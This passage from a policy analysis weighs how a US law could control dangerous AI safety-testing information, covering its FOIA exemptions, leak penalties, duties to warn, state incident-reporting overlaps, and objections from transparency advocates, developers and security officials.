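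- **A rule for originals.** Congress would have to decide whether a developer's own copy comes under control, and if so, from what moment.
- **A named recipient.** Developers would need one office with a secure channel, so that a report did not sit in an ordinary inbox.
- **Rules on readers.** Outside and foreign scientists would need a way to apply, with a background check for the most dangerous material.
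- **A FOIA exemption.** It would have to cite Exemption 3, and also cover copies held by state governments.
- **Limits on use.** The law would settle when regulators and people suing the developer could rely on a report.
- **A ban on leaks, with penalties.** The ban would have to be in the statute itself, because of the *MacLean* decision, and apply to anyone who knowingly received controlled material. Reports to Congress and inspectors general would stay lawful.
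- **A duty to warn.** The agency would have to publish a safe summary within a fixed time and review the remaining restrictions at set intervals.

Under such a law, CAISI could control the transcripts because they are dangerous. It would probably release the overall scores but control the parts of the table that show where the model helps most. The warning would not qualify for control.

The rule for a company's originals would be the hardest to write. If the law left them out, it would have the same gap as the CUI program. Covering them would restrict what the company could publish about research it had paid for, and the company could challenge that restriction under the First Amendment. A narrow rule, such as one covering only step-by-step instructions that an official had reviewed individually, would have a better chance in court.

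California may let AI developers meet the state's incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. New York may do the same, but developers must still send the state's office a copy of each report. Unless Congress overrode that requirement or extended the federal protections to New York's copy, a state agency would hold the same confidential report under weaker rules.

### Objections and replies

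No bill yet contains a category like this, so people have had little reason to criticise one. The likely objections can be inferred from arguments about similar proposals.

Transparency advocates would expect agencies to also use a category for dangerous AI information to hide embarrassing results. They have good reason, since the government has refused to release any part of its testing framework. The duty to warn and the annual incident summaries that California and New York require partly address this concern. But the summaries must be anonymous, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may guess a developer's identity from the tests described. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so officials might protect their anonymity by making the summaries too vague to be useful. Giving outsiders the right to have an independent reviewer read the withheld material would be a stronger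 safeguard.

Advocates could also object that protection from lawsuits would leave victims without evidence. Congress could address this by protecting only the act of reporting. A victim could not sue a developer for telling CAISI about a danger, but could still demand the original transcripts and use them to show what the developer had known. Developers would like this less than PCII's broader protection.

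Kolt and colleagues write that developers worry about losing trade secrets to competitors, damaging their reputation, facing legal liability, and taking these risks while rivals stay silent. A duty to disclose test results might also discourage companies from testing thoroughly. The paper's proposed remedies include anonymous reports, legal safe harbours, and deposits that companies would get back gradually for taking part in good faith. A law that made reporting mandatory would deal with silent rivals more simply, but it would also need to require testing, because a careless developer that ran few tests would have little to report.

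Some of the largest developers now accept mandatory reporting. OpenAI asked Congress for it in September (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic's draft bill shows what a developer might want in exchange. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model would probably soon cause a disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). With these limits, a developer could report the biological finding with less fear of a sudden shutdown, but the government might struggle to prove an imminent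 risk from a planning exercise.

Security officials could argue that material this dangerous should be classified, given how badly some contractors have protected CUI. Gottheimer's point about clearances also supports classification. Classification would suit the NSA's own analysis, such as an assessment of which foreign groups could use the model, but classifying the transcripts would shut out many of the people able to fix the model.

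Officials could also object that a reporting law would create another target for hackers, like CISA's chemical security records. The simplest way to reduce that risk is to collect less information. California's incident form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A federal form could be equally brief and leave transcripts with the developer.
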